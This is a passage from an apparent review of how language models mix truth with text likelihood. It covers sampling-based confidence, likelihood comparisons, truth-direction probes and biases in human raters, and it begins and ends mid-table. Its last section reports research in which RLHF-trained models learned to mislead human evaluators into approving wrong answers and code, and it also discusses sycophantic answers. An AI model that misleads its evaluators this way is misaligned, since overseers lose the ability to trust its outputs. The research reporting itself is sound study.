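| Sydney ten times, in varied wording | 100% | 0 |
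| Canberra six times, Sydney four times | 60% | 0.67 |
| Canberra six times, four other cities once each | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten different cities | 10% | 2.30 |

Differences in wording don't affect the score, because all the ways of saying "Canberra" fall into one group. Unlike semantic confidence, the score also reflects how widely the remaining answers are spread. It works well for detecting invented facts, such as those in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example, which change from one sample to the next.

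The method does not filter out the errors in the first two rows. A model that has learned the wrong capital gives it consistently, so its entropy is as low as if it had learned the right one. Post-training that concentrates probability on one answer lowers entropy whether that answer is right or wrong.

Current models make errors that repeat. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. Three did about as well as chance, or slightly worse, while reporting a mean confidence of 73% to 88%. One model got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, when random matching would do so in about 14. Its errors were systematic, so taking more samples would have made the wrong answer look better established. The task is narrow, and two other models did well on it.

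### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a model's answers alone do not reveal its repeated errors, training it on marked answers might teach it to recognise them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the correct option. The prediction came from a probe trained together with a small add-on to the model.

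They then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or something easier, which they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the options ÷ ln(number of options)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.94 to a wrong option and 0.02 to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 0.02, but its consistency is about 0.79. A prediction that tracks consistency rather than accuracy will be badly wrong here.

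The training worked by the usual standard, raising the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test questions from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using a figure the models wrote.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, even on the many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was close to zero.

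The result was the opposite when the same model was trained and tested on arithmetic. Its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. The further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency.

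Yax and colleagues interpret this as two separate skills. Early in training, a model learns to report how concentrated its own answers are, and this works on any subject. Later it learns how often it is right on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from its test results, and this does not carry over to other kinds. The second skill is of limited practical use, because people who have marked answers for a subject already know a good deal about the model's accuracy there. On subjects without marked answers, the trained prediction mostly replaces repeated sampling with something that takes less computation, and it also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

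The paper suggests that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so that no internal signal distinguishes the two. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a different training method might find a signal that the paper's method missed. The models were also small and answered without reasoning.

### Comparing a claim's likelihood under "true" and "false"

Srey and colleagues return to the likelihood of the claim itself and try to cancel the parts that have nothing to do with truth. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. For a claim y that is either true or false:

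P(true | y) ÷ P(false | y) = [P(y | true) ÷ P(y | false)] × [P(true) ÷ P(false)]

The first bracket compares how often y turns up among true statements with how often it turns up among false ones. The second is the ratio of true to false claims before one has read y. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds that y is true = ln P(y | true) − ln P(y | false) + ln [P(true) ÷ P(false)]

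Nobody knows the real P(y | true), so Srey and colleagues substitute a model's probabilities. They put "The following statement is factually true:" in the prompt and measure the probability of the claim as the continuation. They do the same after "The following statement is factually false:" and subtract one log probability from the other. They divide the result by the number of tokens and average it over five phrasings of the two prompts. Unless they know better, they assume that true and false claims are equally common, which makes the last term zero. A standard curve then turns the log-odds into a probability:

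P(true | y) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The sentences about bats show what cancels. Suppose the wording "Bats are blind" has a probability of 0.05 given its message, whichever prompt comes first, and the message has a probability of 0.002 after the "true" prompt and 0.004 after the "false" one. The ratio is:

(0.002 × 0.05) ÷ (0.004 × 0.05) = 0.5

The 0.05 drops out, and the claim gets a probability of one-third. "Bats possess functional eyesight" might have a wording probability of only 0.001, with its message at 0.010 after "true" and 0.004 after "false". Its ratio is 2.5, which gives 71%. After the "true" prompt the false sentence is ten times as likely as the true one, but the comparison ranks them correctly. (These figures leave out the division by length.)

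Srey and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Let the model's error for each prompt be the gap between its log probability for a claim and the correct one. If the two errors have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, if their correlation is ρ, and if the assumed share of true claims is right, then:

calibration error ≤ σ ÷ (2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

The calibration error here is a root-mean-square gap, not the expected calibration error (ECE). When σ = 1, the bound is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated, 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9, and zero if they are identical. A high correlation is plausible because the same model scores the same words both times, but the theorem does not prove that the correlation is high.

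The score still reflects anything that makes a statement more likely after one prompt than after the other. People who announce a true statement can be mistaken, which would make "Bats are blind" too likely after the "true" prompt. Lists of debunked myths would have the opposite effect, making it more likely after the "false" prompt. The method might therefore detect a popular error if the training text also contains the correction, but it has no source of truth apart from that text.

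### Results in eight languages

The researchers tested the method on 48,680 short statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and science, in matching translations. They used 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of three scores and the ECE of the new score.

| Language | Maximum sequence probability | Normalised P(True) | True–false comparison | ECE of the comparison |
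|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.552 | 0.744 | 0.778 | 0.158 |
| Spanish | 0.575 | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.140 |
| French | 0.588 | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.131 |
| German | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.121 |
| Italian | 0.580 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.123 |
| Portuguese | 0.574 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.123 |
| Thai | 0.538 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.064 |
| Hindi | 0.552 | 0.640 | 0.581 | 0.060 |
| Average | 0.567 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.115 |

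In English, the comparison ranks a true statement above a false one 78% of the time (an AUROC of 0.78), against 55% for maximum sequence probability. The gap is smaller against negative log-likelihood, which also uses only the claim's own probability and reached 0.725 in English. Comparing the two prompts still works better than using either alone. Averaged over languages, the difference between the log probabilities after the "true" and "false" prompts had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for the "true" prompt and 0.60 for the "false" prompt.

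The comparison method and normalised P(True) perform about equally well on average, but their results differ by model and prompt. Normalised P(True) had the higher AUROC in base models (0.78 against 0.74) and in instruction-tuned models with a plain prompt (0.75 against 0.68). With the chat template used for ordinary users' messages, it fell to 0.55, while the comparison method fell only to 0.65. How well a direct question about truth works seems to depend more on how post-training has shaped the model's replies than the comparison method does.

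The method's results in Hindi and Thai are weak, even though these languages have the lowest expected calibration errors (ECE) in the table. Its Brier scores there were 0.248 and 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every claim a probability of 50%. It was well calibrated mainly because its probabilities stayed close to 50% and about half of the claims were true. These two languages also account for its lead in average ECE, since maximum sequence probability had a lower ECE in the other six.

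Dividing by length is one reason such probabilities are close to 50%. If a ten-token claim has a total log-odds of 2, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 88%. Dividing by ten reduces the log-odds to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. The division made almost no difference to the ranking.

The assumption about the share of true claims matters more for anyone using the numbers. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims between 10% and 90%, the ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes, no better than assigning every claim a 50% probability. Supplying the correct share lowered the ECE to as little as 0.04 without changing the ranking, but a person checking unfamiliar claims seldom knows what share is true.

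The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B, without Hindi labels, to give each Hindi claim the same true–false difference in log probability as its English translation. The AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. Training the model to match both English log probabilities, rather than only their difference, left the Hindi AUROC at 0.571. A sentence's likelihood can reasonably vary between languages even though the evidence for its truth should not change. At least part of the model's weakness in Hindi therefore came from how it scored Hindi text rather than from missing knowledge.

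All of these statements were short and simple, and the researchers did not choose them for being popular misconceptions. The experiment shows that comparing likelihoods removes much of the effect of wording, but not how well the method handles widely repeated errors.

### What perfect text probabilities would reveal

A model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly would contain more information about meaning than is apparent from its raw scores. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved this for entailment, the relation in which one sentence cannot be true unless another is. The paper responds to Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

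Their simplest proof assumes writers who pick at random, with equal chances, among all the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when:

P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x)

Suppose a writer has just written "John has at least two cats". Every writer who believes this also believes that John has at least one cat, so is as likely to write that next as to repeat the first sentence. "John has at least three cats" is less likely to follow, because some of these writers don't believe it.

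Real writers do not choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered writers who try to be informative and brief. For them, x entails y exactly when:

P(x, then y) ÷ P(x, then end) = P(y, then y) ÷ P(y, then end)

The right-hand side compares the probability of repeating y with the probability of stopping after y. Repeating y gives the reader no new information, so this ratio reflects only the effort of writing y. If x implies y, writing y after x is just as uninformative, so the two ratios are equal.

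Testing entailment this way assumes that writers say what they believe and gain nothing from redundancy, but people often repeat themselves for emphasis. It also requires the model to estimate very small probabilities accurately. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences in a text collection the size of GPT-3's training data would be enough to test entailment between four-word sentences, but that ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as much text. In experiments with artificial text, they could detect entailment to some extent from simple language models, but they doubted that the neural models of 2022 scored rare text accurately enough.

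Even the result for an ideal model concerns only relations between sentences, and its proof requires only that writers believe what they write. If everyone believed that bats are blind, an ideal model could reveal that "Bats are blind" entails "Some animals are blind", but not that bats can see.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes looking for truth in what stays constant across contexts. It sketches a procedure that prompts a model to propose several perspectives on a question, then extracts what its answers have in common. This should remove claims that depend on one framing or one group's opinions. A misconception that appears from every perspective would survive, as it would with semantic entropy. The paper also considers the objection that enough training data would contain every correlation in every setting, so a model trained on it would not need a separate principle of this kind.

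### Separating "someone wrote this" from "this is true"

The methods above start with a model of text and then try to extract truth from it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed training a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI, to estimate the probability of events instead of their descriptions. The system observes what people write and has to infer whether it is true, treating truth as a hidden cause of the text, because writers can lie or be mistaken.

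A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the design in more detail. Developers first convert the training data into two kinds of statements. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs become plain statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim, with details such as the date. For example, the record "Source A wrote that bats are blind" is true even though bats are not blind.

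A component called the Predictor learns to assign a probability to any statement of either kind. Whenever a source claims X, a second component, the Explainer, has to propose "X is true" as one possible explanation of why the source wrote it, along with any others it finds. Training favours explanations that account well for all the data. A user can then ask about X itself and get a probability. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* in which a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and receives 0.05.

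A small calculation shows why separating what is true from what is likely to be written could help. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each of three websites would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If all three make it independently, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 three times, and the probability that it is true reaches 77%. If two of them copied the third, the odds rise by that factor only once, and the probability is 60%. A measurement that is ten times as likely if the claim is false would then lower the probability from 60% to 13%, even though all three websites still make the claim. A model of text would still give the claim a high probability, because it predicts what people write.

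The same separation would change how the system treats a user's opinion. It would take "I believe the answer is B" as a record of what someone said, which is evidence about B only to the extent that such people tend to be right.

Plain statements of fact are rare outside science and mathematics, so the Predictor might learn little about how to use them elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's proposals give it practice on every subject. Even with this practice, the Predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "well-informed people would write X", which would fit most of the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will instead learn to treat such statements as being about hidden facts, because one fact can explain many sources at once. They say this assumption needs testing.

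Krestnikov's experiments give some reason for caution, because a consistent falsehood usually did about as well as the truth when the two were equally common. But those models had only text to predict, with no measurements labelled as such and no record of sources, so the result may not apply to models that have these.

Under their assumptions, Bengio and colleagues show that with enough computation the Predictor's probabilities for observable statements approach those that Bayes' rule gives from the data. Cases where the Predictor is confident but the probabilities from Bayes' rule don't justify it become vanishingly rare. Those probabilities can still be wrong if the data are misleading or the starting assumptions are poor. The paper also specifies what the conversion of the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished procedure for it. A large part of the problem is deciding who claimed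 what, and on what evidence, across the whole web.

No experiment has yet shown whether the idea works. The papers on LawZero's research page in November 2026 include theory, a non-technical overview and a study of whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations, but no test of a trained Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to estimate whether other AI systems' actions could cause harm.

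## Do models represent truth internally, apart from likelihood?

Even if a model's outputs mix truth with likelihood, its activations might represent the two separately. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers look for a separate representation of truth by training probes. They run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations from one layer, usually at the full stop, and fit a small classifier to them without changing the model.

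The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the same kind of curve as Platt scaling. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

A probe can score well on statements like those it was trained on by detecting anything that accompanies truth in them, such as likelihood. In "The city of Paris is in France", for example, the true ending is also the likely one. To show convincingly that it detects truth, a probe has to work on other topics and sentence forms, including statements where the truth is less likely than the falsehood. It should also beat a classifier that sees only the wording. If the model uses the signal, changing the activations along the probe's direction should change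 the model's answers about what is true.

### The case for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early argument for an internal signal of truth in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a small neural network, or probe, on the activations of two models with about 7 billion parameters, using all but one of their topics for training and the one left out for testing (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). According to a survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the probe was 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after five examples. But other researchers soon found that these probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

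Negation is a useful test because a negated statement can be true but unlikely as text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured how closely the truth of simple statements correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned them.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
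| "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" | 0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set from text that makes no factual claims, ending each passage with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. A probe trained on this set learns to detect only likelihood. It did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones.

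Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated this test with a classifier given only the wording. The classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97.

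The same audit also reports that probes trained only on "larger than" failed on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The probe that scored 0.07 was nearly always wrong, so it still separated true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed.

Marks and Tegmark suggest how this can happen. Suppose the activations encode both whether a statement is true and whether its terms are closely associated, each as +1 or −1. In plain statements about cities the two always agree, so a probe trained on those statements can give truth a weight of 1 and association a weight of 2 without misclassifying any of them.

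| Statement | Truth | Association | Score (truth + 2 × association) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The probe ranks the plain statements perfectly and the negated ones exactly backwards. When a probe is trained on both kinds, relying on association no longer helps it fit the data. Adding negated statements to the training data did improve Marks and Tegmark's probes, though mostly on other negated statements. In the comparisons of size, the order of the two numbers could play the same part as negation.

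They also tested whether the models used these directions. They asked each model to label Spanish translations as true or false and shifted its activations along a probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. A direction from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 and 0.97 in the 13B model. But the direction from the control set, which contains no facts, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on these translations, so this experiment separates them less well than the transfer tests do.

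### Finding truth without labels

All these probes need statements labelled true or false, which is a drawback when nobody knows the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic instead of labels. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong, so the probabilities that the two answers are true should add up to 1.

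Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. It then looks for a direction that minimises:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency. Without the second, a probe could score perfectly by answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

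The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. When the method was applied to the same model's activations, its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so the researchers scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

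Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can pass the consistency test without tracking truth. For any property that only some questions have, such as mentioning an animal, a probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when a question has the property, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The probe's answers are always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero no matter how many of them are wrong.

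The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the search finds them in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

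The information about the reviews was still visible in Chinchilla's activations, but it was less prominent than the distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption that once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the next most prominent feature will be knowledge. This assumption is a serious problem for oversight because what a user believes, or what most people would say, is also consistent under negation.

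### Unusual wording

If a truth signal is independent of likelihood, it should survive rewording that preserves the meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from Star Wars. They measured how unusual each version was to the model by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised average token probability. If a model gives every token a probability of one-tenth, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity generally contained word sequences that were rarer in that text.

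Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in accuracy suggests that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations. The drop can't be due to applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, two kinds of probe and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of each decline, where a more negative number means a faster decline.

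| Model | Simple statements: neural network probe | Linear probe | P(True) | Exam questions (MMLU): neural network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.89 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −3.35 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

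The paper calls these slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1. The reported slopes are safest for comparing methods within a model.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the probes lost accuracy much faster than P(True) did. The model computes its answer to "is this correct?" from its activations, so the information must still have been in them, at least when the model was prompted for it. The researchers tried only six of the model's 80 layers, none of them between the 28th and the eighth from the end, and may have missed the best ones. Gemma's flat slopes also call for caution. A probe that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose, which could explain even slopes of exactly zero. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for this reason.

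Familiarity alone doesn't explain some of the results. Translation did more damage than its perplexity would predict, and subject areas whose questions had lower perplexity were not reliably more robust. Negation didn't reduce the new probes' accuracy, so earlier probes failed on "not" because of how researchers had trained them, even though the activations contained the answer. Typos can also keep a model from judging whether a statement is true by hiding which city or person it is about.

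### True, false and neither

A probe with two labels classifies every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model hasn't learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this and to the common assumptions that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned and that the last token carries the whole signal. *LLMs Know More than They Show* also found that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, and that using those tokens greatly improved error detection.

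Their own probe, sAwMIL, examines every token in a statement and learns which ones carry a signal. It combines three classifiers, for true, false and neither, and can return several labels or none when no single label clearly fits. They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

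Three common probes were moderately accurate on the kind of statement they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other kinds. They often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their training data contained no "neither" statements and the researchers added that option afterwards. sAwMIL transferred better. Shifting activations along its "true" direction also had a larger specific effect on the probability of correct words (0.44) than shifting them along the direction found by Marks and Tegmark's average-difference probe (0.16). A third probe, which treats negation separately, scored 0.41 despite transferring poorly.

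Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Some of this asymmetry could come from using three labels. Suppose true statements sit at +t on average, false ones at −t, and invented ones at n, at right angles to t. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is then 1.5t − 0.5n, and the corresponding direction for the false group is −1.5t − 0.5n. If t and n have the same length, the cosine similarity of these directions is −0.8, compared with −1 for exact opposites. If n is three times as long as t, the similarity is 0, even though the true and false averages are still exact opposites.

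The "neither" signal is also ambiguous. It could mark claims for which the model has no evidence either way, or just names it has never seen, which also get a low likelihood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements stand in for missing knowledge and need further validation.

### Do probes transfer?

Much of the newer work trains a probe in one setting and tests it in another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. Fiction is an informative case because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story.

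The probes did little better than chance on sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if the model had switched to it after a user with claimed expertise endorsed it. But if the user's opinion had changed the model's estimate of what was true, the model would not be lying, and a good truth probe should not flag the answer. Probes trained on four of the types transferred better to sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model (0.74) than in the post-trained version (0.62), so post-training seems to have moved sycophancy further from those four types.

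A single probe trained on all the data, including sycophancy, did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But a probe could also succeed by adding up separate detectors, each active on only one kind of data, and they concede that the general direction may be such a combination. When they steered Llama 8B on factual questions, the general direction lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, while most of the directions specific to one kind of data slightly raised it.

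Transfer also depends on how much processing a statement requires. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, which is hard to explain by shared wording. But a probe trained on plain city statements classified the negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, and recovered only in the middle layers. The early layers apparently encode something like association, and a signal closer to truth emerges later.

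Transfer failed when the task required counting, such as checking whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The model represented the information, but in a form that the probe trained on the easier task could not detect. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the best direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

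Results differ between models too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes for correctness transfer between three datasets. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label when moved to a different dataset. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse than that guess on average. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which also studied small models, a single direction captures less of the available signal when a model has learned fewer of the facts.

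*Social Priors* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to Qwen3-32B did not degrade when applied unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model, which matters for anyone using probes to check implanted facts. But very high scores after fine-tuning can be misleading. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes distinguishing honest from dishonest conditions transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU with an AUROC above 0.99 in four of five models. Before fine-tuning, the best probes reached only 0.73 to 0.84. According to the paper, the probes may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning itself.

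Probes transferred better in larger models in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, but larger models showed the fastest decline in Haller and colleagues' experiments. None of the models in these studies has more than 70 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well probes work on today's leading models.

### A fragile signal or a blend?

One reading of this evidence is that models represent truth but compute it reliably only for simple claims in ordinary wording. Probes trained on statements about numbers also work on statements about Spanish words, and a probe ranks negated statements correctly even when the most likely ones are false, which likelihood can't explain. On this view, many failures come from the probes, because researchers chose the wrong layer or trained on statements in which truth always coincided with something else.

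On the other reading, the signal mixes truth with familiarity, association or common belief, in proportions that depend on the layer and the data. This would explain why early layers get negation backwards, why unusual wording makes even newly trained probes less accurate, and why a direction learned from likelihood alone can change a model's true-or-false answers.

The transfer results favour the first reading for short, uncontroversial statements, at least in the larger models, but they can't show that it holds for disputed ones. Marks and Tegmark note that their statements don't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Negated statements don't separate the two either, because people commonly believe that Paris is not in Japan. Training a probe on TruthfulQA doesn't settle the matter, since the probe could learn the style differences that Namjoo and colleagues found between the dataset's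 true and false answers.

A better test would train a probe on statements about capital cities and sums, then apply it to popular misconceptions. If the probe ranked "Bats possess functional eyesight" above "Bats are blind" in a model that repeats the myth, the model's activations would contain information missing from its answer. Probes and answers sometimes disagree, though Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, argue that this need not mean the model is lying. If the probe ranked the myth higher, it might be detecting common belief, or it might be correctly detecting that the model has learned the myth as fact.

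## Do people and AI judges mistake fluency for truth?

Probes are still research tools, so in practice judging a model's outputs means reading them. Users decide whether to believe an answer, paid raters compare responses, and developers often have another language model rate them. Many of these judgements become training rewards, which make the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. If judges give credit for polished wording, training can therefore make polished errors more common.

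Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*).

Readers can notice a fluent chatbot's errors and still rate it the same as a curt, correct one. Suppose they take off one point for errors and add one for fluent language on a five-point scale. A fluent, correct chatbot might then get 4.5 and a curt, wrong one 2.5, while the fluent, wrong one and the curt, correct one both get 3.5. Training a model on these ratings wouldn't favor curt, correct answers over fluent, wrong ones.

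A conversational manner can also make false health claims more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them incorrect information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger works better than chemotherapy against cancer.

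### Raters and assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied ratings by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. One group rated responses from several models on a scale from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked ten types of error in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals.

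Raters may let a factual error pass because they don't mind it or because they don't see it. To find out whether tone hides errors, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate.

The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer when they checked. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

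General impressions seem to affect these judgements too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written to a different request. This made the response irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to mark factual errors regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these responses. The researchers suspect that people first decide whether a response is good and then judge its details accordingly.

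Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the training was responsible.

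The crowdworkers didn't need to be experts on the topics to do any of this. The researchers' checks suggest that more careful reading finds more errors. But those checks were the standard of comparison, so we can't use them to tell whether careful readers have a smaller bias of the same kind.

### Training a model to win approval

Skilled judges who can see the evidence can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and they could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct,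 and could run it on their own test cases.

The evaluators judged outputs from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward learned from people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' replies. They had no large collection of human ratings for programs. They instead rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

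| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
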